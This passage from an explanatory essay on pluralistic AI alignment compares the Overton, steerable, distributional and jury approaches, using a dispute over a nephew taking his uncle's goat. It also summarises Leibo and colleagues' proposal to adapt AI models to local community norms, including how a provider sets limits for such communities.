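| Overton | The answer covers the range of acceptable views | Some condemn him for his uncle's loss, and others think custom allows it |
| Steerable | The model adapts to the user's outlook | "Wrong" for a member of A, "permitted" for a member of B |
| Distributional | Answers vary in the same proportions as people's views | "Wrong" 60% of the time and "permitted" 40% |
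| Jury | Many people's views contribute to a single answer | One verdict or a compromise, such as that he may take the goat but must replace it |

An answer that covers several views helps someone who wants advice, because they learn that the case is disputed and why. It is much less useful when the system has to choose one action, such as which of two patients gets a kidney. A steerable model may just repeat what people already believe. A distributional model is useful for simulating a population in research, but if used as a judge, it would condemn one nephew and excuse another for the same act.

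In Tessler and colleagues' version of the jury approach, a language model reads group members' opinions and drafts statements for the whole group. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner, and the model revises it. This might help groups A and B find a compromise about the nephew, but they might instead agree on a statement that avoids mentioning him.

### Local norms

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that even pluralistic alignment focuses too much on making a single AI system represent everyone. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and a common sense of what is *appropriate* in a given situation, not because people share values or would share them if they understood one another better. People who lose a dispute usually accept the result if they consider the system legitimate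 or can't escape it.

They would like AI systems to work similarly. A large company would provide a basic model with safety and legal safeguards, and communities and smaller developers would adapt copies of it to their own norms. A comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country would have different limits from one for a secular country. Each copy would also get more information about its situation, such as where the user is and what the product is for.

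Adapting a separate model to each village avoids forcing one verdict on both. The model for a village where most people think like group B would advise letting the nephew keep the goat, and the model for a village where most people think like group A would advise against it. If a nephew from the first village took a goat from an uncle in the second, the two models would give conflicting advice, and the families would need a court or another accepted way to settle the dispute.

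People in the same community often disagree, as students and poorer adults did in Philadelphia, so adapting a model to a village's majority could leave its minority worse off than a model that presents both views would. Leibo and colleagues also admit that a shared sense of what is appropriate can keep bad practices going.

They discuss a harder case, in which an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They don't think one answer covers every case of when the provider of the basic model should prevent such uses. They argue that a society can fairly easily tolerate one odd person, but that large groups find it much harder to tolerate smaller groups they consider unacceptable. The provider still has to set some limits for every community, and people will disagree about those too. For example, if the provider bans advice that helps people harm others, it has to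 decide whether the ban covers telling a nephew that he may take his uncle's only goat.
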